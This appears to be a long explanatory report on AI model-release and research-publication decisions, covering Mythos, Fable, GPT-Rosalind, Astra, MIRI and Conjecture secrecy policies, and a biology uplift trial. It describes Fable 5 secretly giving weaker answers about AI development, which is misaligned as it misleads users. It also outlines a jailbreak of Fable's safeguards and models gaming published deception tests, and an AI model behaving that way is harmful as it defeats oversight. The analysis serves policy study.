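MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing access to academics. The resulting headlines included "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and outsiders could not check them because OpenAI had published only a short list of risks. EFF also rejected the company's comparison of its decision to the responsible disclosure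 of software flaws, arguing that no patch could fix people's willingness to believe fake news.

Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the right response depends on whether a technology is destructive or deceptive. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph. He therefore thought publicity was the best defence against synthetic text, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it wanted a short delay. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that Photoshop was a poor precedent, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

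OpenAI later conceded part of the charge when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the threat from less skilled users was "not as immediate as we previously thought". The best evidence for this is that OpenAI had found no misuse of the 774-million-parameter version since releasing it in August, although people judged its text nearly as credible as the largest model's, but this covered less than three months. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the immediate danger from amateurs. It could not tell whether it had also overestimated the danger from governments, because its monitoring could not detect skilled users.

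### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use such flaws to attack systems. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Under an initiative described in its *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped to give defenders a head start over attackers.

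Anthropic published much more specific evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Given flaws in an older version of Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Comparing the two models comes close to measuring marginal risk, at least relative to Anthropic's earlier model. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, give the model's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for restricting it.

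More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could not check most of the individual discoveries. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims difficult to verify. They published cryptographic commitments to some of the withheld documents and promised to release each one no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier disputed Anthropic's account in *Anthropic’s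 Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the institute tested whether the model could carry out attacks, whereas Schneier was writing about finding flaws. Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous is therefore strongest for its ability to exploit flaws.

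### GPT-Rosalind

On 16 April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) limits access to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and admit only approved users. At first they also had to be enterprise customers in the United States, but OpenAI later opened access to eligible organisations worldwide.

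OpenAI justified the restriction by citing the need for safeguards against biological misuse, but its announcement reports only how well the model does useful work, not how much it would help someone cause harm. In one test, which used unpublished RNA sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of the model's ten attempts at a prediction task beat more than 95 per cent of earlier scores by human experts. Such skill might also help an attacker, but the test was not designed to measure that.

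The published scores also leave the marginal risk unclear. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 27.5 per cent on a test of medicinal chemistry, compared with 25.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, a widely available model. On a test of help with laboratory procedures, it scored 63.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. If these tests also reflect dangerous abilities, anyone refused access to GPT-Rosalind could get most of the same help from GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 may refuse questions that GPT-Rosalind answers for approved scientists, and the restriction would then matter more than the scores suggest. To judge how much it matters, an outsider would need to know how both models respond to dangerous requests.

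### The Commerce Department's order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that the company kept for selected users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that Fable would block responses in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would usually answer instead.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order used export control law, and Fortune (2026) reports that it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and AP's *Anthropic Said Friday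 it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

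This is an argument from marginal risk. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, outside companies and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a broad range of dangerous abilities. In support, Anthropic also argued that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable with current methods, so recalling a model whenever someone found one would stop all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

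On the public evidence, the order was much broader than the danger warranted. If the concern was a method of finding software flaws, the government could have asked Anthropic to disable those functions while it investigated, instead of making a rule about nationality that ended access for everyone. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and the government may have known something it did not share.

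On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The more capable model therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who was using the models. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the department withdrew them for both models (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. His wording leaves it unclear whether the models had become safer or the department had changed its mind about them.

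### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. An unnamed source cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The limit lasted until July.

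OpenAI could in principle have refused this request, just as the journals could have refused to redact the H5N1 papers. But the Commerce Department had just shown what it could do to a company's products, and OpenAI saw agreement as a path to a public launch. The company publicly objected to making such arrangements permanent because they kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders.

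Neither company could consult a published standard. An executive order in June had asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review 30 days before release, but the government had not yet established how the review would work. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Without a standard, a developer can't tell in advance what evidence would justify a release, which could produce the chilling effect that Evans and colleagues feared for biology.

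### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted part of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on its own initiative. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's safety rules. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

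OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to release Astra generally but restrict its advanced cybersecurity functions, giving them first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Most people could still use the model for other work, so this would be less burdensome than withholding it entirely.

This arrangement depends on the public version refusing dangerous requests. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports OpenAI's finding that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests when testers tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. But a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least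 one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer may be of little use to an attacker. But because repeated attempts can succeed where a single one fails, developers also monitor accounts for them.

### Publishing results without the model

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, so readers can verify those results without using the model. The manuscripts alone do not establish how often the model failed or how much human help it had.

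Anthropic, by contrast, kept most of Mythos Preview's discoveries secret along with the model. Publishing an unpatched software flaw is dangerous whether a person or a machine found it, while a new theorem seldom helps anyone cause harm, although one that broke a widely used cipher would. A developer that withholds a model therefore still needs to assess each of the model's results separately when deciding what to publish.

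### The charge of commercial interest

A company may also profit from withholding a model, because the announcement attracts attention and the company can sell the restricted version to chosen customers. Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Altman runs a competitor, OpenAI, which restricted its own model Astra less than five months after Mythos appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

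Safety and business interests overlapped most clearly in the case of Fable 5. Its system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, disclosed that the model would give weaker answers, without telling users, to requests about advanced AI development, such as how to build the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic's competitors are among the people most likely to make such requests. Fortune (2026) reports that this concealment angered researchers and developers. An open refusal would have withheld the same help without misleading anyone.

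Some evidence also weighs against a purely commercial explanation. Anthropic passed up general sales of Mythos Preview, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never published a model card for a model it was not selling. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, though free credits can also attract future customers. OpenAI says that tighter security for its strongest models caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

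A profitable restriction may still be justified. Outsiders usually cannot determine a company's motives, but they can check whether its decisions follow from its stated evidence. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, explaining that it now had more confidence in its safeguards. The testing before the launch makes this plausible. But a company under pressure to sell its best model would probably have said the same, so a judgement by independent testers, published before the release, would have been better evidence.

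### Whether defenders got protection in time

Project Glasswing provides the best test of a defender-first window, because several organisations have counted the repairs. Firefox is the clearest success. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. The fixes came at least five weeks before OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6, the comparable model, on 26 June, so some protection was in place before a known rival caught up. Nobody knows whether a government or criminal group already had a similar tool, or whether attackers would have found those particular flaws.

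Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Most of their fixes are not public, but Anthropic says Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. It also says the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Repairs to open-source software were much slower. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total for flaws of all severities at 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported.

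Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after almost five months. The ledger showed 202 flaws as fixed, or 0.8 per cent of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed. That percentage understates the project's progress, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone. Of the roughly 2,300 reported findings that remained valid, 9 per cent were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, a figure Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger.

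The ledger also gives reason to doubt the original alarm. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings and marked 2 as duplicates, more than the number fixed. This balance could change, because withdrawing a mistaken report may take less time than repairing a real flaw. Among flaws rated by both the AI and a program's maintainers, the AI rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3 per cent of the same findings.

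The main obstacle was a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Meanwhile, businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. That total is not directly comparable with the open-source total, since the businesses' flaws may have been easier to fix. But the difference suggests that for much open-source software, exclusive access to a better model achieves little unless someone also pays for the repairs.

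Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack systems that have not been updated. The counts of repaired flaws do not measure how many users had installed the patches.

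## Publishing AI safety research that can also be misused

Much AI safety research can help attackers as well as defenders. A paper on how a model can cause harm lets other people check the finding and prepare for the harm, but it may also help someone cause it. Safety research can also help developers build more capable models sooner. Researchers who expect very capable AI to be dangerous count this as a harm even if nobody misuses the paper.

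### What a safety paper can give away

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can, for example, write exploits or help someone make a pathogen. If a laboratory publishes the test tasks with the model's successful answers, readers get some of that dangerous help. Publishing the tasks alone can make the test unreliable. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), two AI safety researchers, warn that developers may train their models against published tests for deception. The models would then pass those tests but might still deceive people in ways nobody had thought to test. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want researchers to keep some tests in reserve.

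Reports of weaknesses in safeguards describe how to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Warning defenders before publication is harder in AI research than with ordinary software flaws. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, explains that AI researchers often don't know whom to tell. Realistic fake video, for example, exploits human eyesight, which no company can fix. Searching for the right people may also reveal that the technique exists.

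A weakness in one hosted model is the easiest to handle, because its developer can fix it for every user at once. If the same weakness affects many models, the researcher has to tell several competing companies, and nobody can repair the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A short delay in publication is therefore easier to justify for the hosted model, because the delay can end when the developer fixes the weakness.

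Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Their findings might reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but they might also show engineers how to build a better model. Redacting a paper does little to prevent the second use, because the insight that makes the paper useful for safety is usually the one an engineer would want.

### MIRI's policy of keeping results private

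The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, studies how to prevent AI systems that are more intelligent than people from causing a catastrophe. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the problem of dangerous AI research in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

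In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained MIRI's policy with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. Soares argued that MIRI should spread its ideas about safe AI as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might speed up dangerous AI if they resembled probability theory. He thought it very difficult to tell in advance which ideas were which, so he favoured "potentially very long" delays.

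He acknowledged that this worry matters less if existing methods are already close to producing very capable AI, because new theory would then have little time to influence the field. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time remained, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if the time was short.

Soares also thought that secrecy would make MIRI's own researchers more productive, the reverse of its usual chilling effect. They had been avoiding whole areas of thought because they had not yet worked out whether ideas there might be dangerous. After MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, the researchers said they thought more freely. They could now share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only before sharing it more widely. However, the evidence is the researchers' own accounts, and nobody compared their output with and without the policy.

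Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less outside criticism, and lose the chance to help others working on the same problems. Donors would also find it harder to judge whether the work was worth funding.

At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on its private research. By 2024, it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its stated objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Outsiders cannot study the failed research, so another group may repeat it. The programme might also have failed if MIRI had published its work, so its failure is not evidence that secrecy was a mistake.

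The difficulty donors face in judging secret research came up in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, when someone asked for a breakdown of its projects, including at least the hours spent on any too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI had led to the secrecy policy years earlier, but was not why MIRI published no exhaustive list of its outputs and spending. Once an organisation is known to keep dangerous results secret, people may assume that safety explains other gaps in what it publishes.

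### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out more detailed rules. Conjecture was a new AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It classed each project as secret, private or public. Staff could discuss secret projects only with people on a written list, and private projects only with named groups, such as another safety organisation. They could discuss public projects with anyone.

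Conjecture justified the written lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. With five people, it is 77 per cent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why a company might keep secrets from most of its staff.

The policy made it much easier to restrict a project than to publish it. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. Publishing a private project required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Outside approval is a useful check on a team's optimism about its own work. But giving every member a veto lets the most cautious one block publication, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

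Conjecture's list of presumed hazards included even the company's interest in an already published technique for training models faster. Staff were not to reveal that interest, because doing so might draw other people's attention to the technique. If someone asked directly, however, they were to admit that the company hid some information and explain why.

Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, but there is no known public record of what the reviews found, how many projects became secret, or whether anything leaked. The document is therefore more useful as a model for other organisations' rules than as evidence that such rules work.

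### The debate over interpretability research

In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether researchers should publish work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify which parts of a model perform each calculation. They first gave reasons to publish. The problem probably needs many people who can build on one another's results, and newcomers rarely see documents that circulate among friends. Publishing also helps researchers find jobs and funding and brings new people into the field. Researchers take more care over work that others will check.

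Outside checks are especially important for claims that a model is safe. If a company announces that it has examined its model's internal workings and found no sign of deception, nobody else can judge that claim without knowing the method, which may be unable to detect deception at all. Keeping the method secret to prevent misuse would also protect a careless claim from scrutiny.

However, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability could make models more capable. An attempt to make a model easier to understand might directly improve it. A discovery about existing models might inspire someone to design a better one. Tools that show what a model has learned could help engineers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of direct improvement, but they found two papers on improving models that cited Anthropic's work on "induction heads" as a core motivation,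 and their authors confirmed this. Induction heads are parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern and continue it. For example, if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry".

Two papers are a small effect, and Hobbhahn and Chan say that most progress in AI has come from general insights and trial and error. But they expect interpretability to become more useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same rate, so it may have been harmless in the past only because it was not yet good enough to help anyone. They also point out that a few findings have most of the impact. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

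Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sees a larger effect. He credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another, with many fundamental improvements to models. His view differs from Hobbhahn and Chan's partly because he counts informal analysis as interpretability, while they were discussing a more specific kind of research.

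The post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* drew replies from both sides. One commenter argued that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on making models more capable, that publishing almost certainly helps safety to catch up. By this measure, publishing helps only when it saves safety researchers more time than it saves developers. Suppose that safety researchers need 10 more years to learn how to control very capable AI, and that developers will build it in 8. If publishing a set of results saves safety researchers a year and developers three months, the gap shrinks from 24 months to 15. If it saves developers 18 months instead, the gap grows to 30 months.

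Another commenter doubted that anyone could find results that save mainly safety researchers' time. On this view, knowledge about AI is "all one tech tree", like quantum mechanics, which does not divide into separate parts for reactors and bombs. The post also includes the opinion of a researcher named Lucius, who thinks people will need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2. He expects that this understanding would probably also lead to much more capable models.

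The commenter 1a3orn answered that advocates of secrecy treat interpretability as a search for one great insight. Much of it consists of building tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. 1a3orn would accept models becoming more capable six months sooner if everyone could then look inside them fairly easily. This is a strong objection to keeping a software tool private, but a weaker one to withholding a purely theoretical discovery. Someone else replied that engineers could assemble parts they understand into a system that nobody understands, and so gain the extra capability without the safety.

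Soares later took a milder position than MIRI's 2018 policy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve models, and that keeping it private would hinder the field's growth. But he expected the field to reach such insights before it solved the safety problem, and he wanted researchers to stop publishing before it reached them. They could still share results within a network of organisations that had promised not to use them to build more capable AI.

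Nobody in these discussions had a tested way to run such a network. When asked how to keep results within a trusted circle, one supporter said he mostly meant a single research group, because he had no better idea. Large companies could manage this more easily than independent researchers. Researchers who reach the dangerous point would also have to recognise the significance of their result before publishing it.

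Hobbhahn and Chan recommend choosing the audience according to the result. Researchers can show a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about safety, put it on a public preprint server, or submit it to a major conference. Most readers on preprint servers and at major conferences want to improve models. A paper that confirms an earlier finding is safe to publish widely, and a method for detecting what a model has learned usually is too. A basic discovery about how models work should go to a few trusted people first.

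Two other researchers quoted in the post thought that the choice of project mattered more than the choice of audience. Stephen Casper suggested that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results. Neel Nanda likewise thought that researchers should probably replace most projects that would cause harm if published with something safer. He opposed trying to trace every indirect effect because he thought it would paralyse people. A researcher could instead ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without adding to anyone's understanding of them. This is easier to answer than whether an idea might matter in ten years, but a researcher who asked only this would miss the kind of danger that worried MIRI.

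### Review before publication

Other people can also check an author's judgement before publication. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. It says individual researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should routinely discuss those consequences. Research group leaders should review projects earlier and praise people who identify harmful effects. Conferences and journals should consider a paper's likely consequences during peer review and have a separate process for evaluating papers by their risk.

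The white paper lists risks of following its advice, including resentment of badly run reviews and a false sense of security. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which advised the Partnership, had similarly warned that a statement about a paper's effects is worse than useless if it becomes an "ethics stamp" on poor research. The institute proposed stricter requirements for riskier papers and a record of the papers that reviewers reject as too dangerous. This record would also supply some of the evidence missing from the case histories, which rarely include research that was successfully kept secret.

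In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors answer yes, no or not applicable to whether their paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. The question is about what authors release, so it does not fit a paper whose danger lies in the method it describes. The checklist also comes late, because AI researchers routinely post their papers on a public server before any conference has reviewed them, and rejecting a dangerous paper that is already public does not stop people from reading it.

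Laboratories can review research before publishing it. In a 2019 statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google said that it reviews research for possible abuse before making it available, and considers how unique the work is and whether anything can reduce the harm. A forum discussion, *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it considers no research area automatically safe to publish and has a formal procedure for difficult cases. Outsiders cannot tell from either statement how often a review changes a decision.

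Internal reviewers may share the authors' wish to publish. They may also, as the Partnership on AI warns, present protecting the company's intellectual property as social responsibility. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes review boards drawn from a laboratory's safety and security teams, though their members would still work for the company. It also proposes a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release, and private, time-stamped repositories for unpublished findings. These would let researchers claim credit later, as a cryptographic commitment would.

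The details of a review matter, as omissions from companies' announcements in 2026 show. Anthropic withheld information about unpatched flaws that would have helped attackers directly, while OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Rosalind left out a measure of danger that would have given them little practical help.

Many AI researchers seem to support reviewing research for possible harms before it is published. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and about six in ten of the 524 respondents agreed that machine-learning institutions should conduct such reviews. Only about 17 per cent of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey also took place before chatbots made the misuse of language models a familiar worry. Researchers who support review may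 still object when an institution withholds a paper.

### An example: a model that passes a dangerous test

Suppose a laboratory tests a new model on 60 problems in planning biological experiments, each resembling a step in making a dangerous pathogen. With its safeguards off, the model solves 36. The laboratory's previous model solved 12, and biology graduates with internet access solved 15. With its safeguards on, the new model answers only 3 correctly. The laboratory decides to postpone the release and add more safeguards. The public, other developers and a regulator all have reasons to want the results, but they need different parts of them.

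| Audience | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The type of danger, the four scores, who checked them, the decision and a date for reviewing it | The problems, the model's answers, and which steps it solved |
| Other developers | The design of the test, how testers drew out the ability, some of the problems, and which safeguards worked | The model's answers and the methods used to train it |
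| The regulator | The full record, including failed runs, and a way to repeat the test | A copy of the weights, and trade secrets unrelated to the danger |

The public most needs the comparison scores. If the laboratory announced only that its model had solved 60 per cent of the problems, readers could not tell whether this was more than people could already do. If it announced only that the model was safe with its safeguards on, readers would not learn what could happen if someone removed the safeguards. Listing the steps the model solved would be more hazardous than publishing the total, because an attacker would learn which steps the model could help with.

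Other developers need to know how the testers drew out the ability. Suppose the model solved only 10 problems when asked plainly, but 36 after the testers gave it access to scientific software. A rival that tried only plain questions might wrongly conclude that its own model was harmless. The laboratory can send these details privately, but it should still expect them to spread and rivals to learn that a model can do such work, which may encourage a careless rival to pursue the ability.

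The test's creator can protect it by sharing 30 of its 60 problems and leaving the other 30 with an independent tester. If a rival's model then solves 3 of the shared problems and 17 of the hidden ones, the rival has probably trained it to fail the shared problems, and most of the ability remains. If the model solves 3 of each, the improvement is more likely to be real. Publishing all 60 problems would make this check impossible.

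The regulator has to see the dangerous material, because otherwise it would be relying on the laboratory's account of its own model. It can run the test on the laboratory's computers, which avoids creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Conjecture's calculation about leaks applies to the regulator's staff too, so it is better to give secure access to five biologists than to a whole department.

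The regulator's biologists may also find that the laboratory was wrong. If they showed that 20 of the 36 answers would fail in a real experiment, the model's score would drop to 16, about what the graduates with internet access scored. The laboratory should then publish the correction and reconsider the delay, which it could do without printing any of the problems.

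## Trials, tests and forecasts of the danger that AI access adds

An uplift trial measures how much more people can do with an AI model's help, whereas a high score on written biology problems shows only that the model can answer hard questions. In a trial, researchers recruit people with similar skills, randomly divide them into two groups, and give both the same task. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use AI models. Because only chance decides who gets the models, a large difference in success is probably due to the models.

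A trial gives the most direct evidence available of marginal risk, because the internet-only group provides the baseline that any estimate of that risk needs. But the volunteers work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

### A laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

Most early uplift studies asked people to write plans or find information, and the few laboratory studies were very small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers were mainly from Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

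The tasks represented steps in reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the three "core" tasks, participants kept human cells alive over several generations, assembled pieces of DNA, and produced a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They also had to measure small volumes of liquid and count RNA molecules. The laboratory was fully equipped, but the instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

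The AI group had 77 members and could use every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 participants could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

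| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Counting RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that completion of all three core tasks, shown in the last row, would be their main result, since anyone who fails one of them cannot make a virus. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three. That difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference for any single task across all participants.

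Some results suggested that the models helped. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. This evidence is limited because leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less alike, and one significant result among several tests may be luck. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group.

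### What the trial leaves open

The main result depended on very few people. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, above the internet group's 6.6 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

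Hong and colleagues therefore ran a further analysis that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true ratio has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. If 12 per cent of people succeed at a task using only the internet, the estimate implies that 17 per cent would succeed with AI, with a range from 9 to 31 per cent. They chose this analysis after they knew how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the one they had announced in advance, although other versions of the model gave similar combined estimates.

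The trial's results make a tenfold effect on novices very unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025, which is useful because some arguments for restriction assume an effect of that size. But the effects that remain plausible can still include some that justify publishing a model and others that justify withholding it. Suppose that publishing a model has a benefit of 1, an attack has a harm of 1,000, and the chance of an attack without the model is 0.2 per cent. Suppose also that the model multiplies this chance by the same ratio as success at a typical task. At a ratio of 1.42, release adds 0.084 percentage points to the chance of an attack, an expected harm of 0.84, so the developer should publish. At 2.62, the expected harm is 3.24, so the developer should not. A more precise trial could reverse the decision, because the answer changes at a ratio of 1.5, very close to the best estimate.

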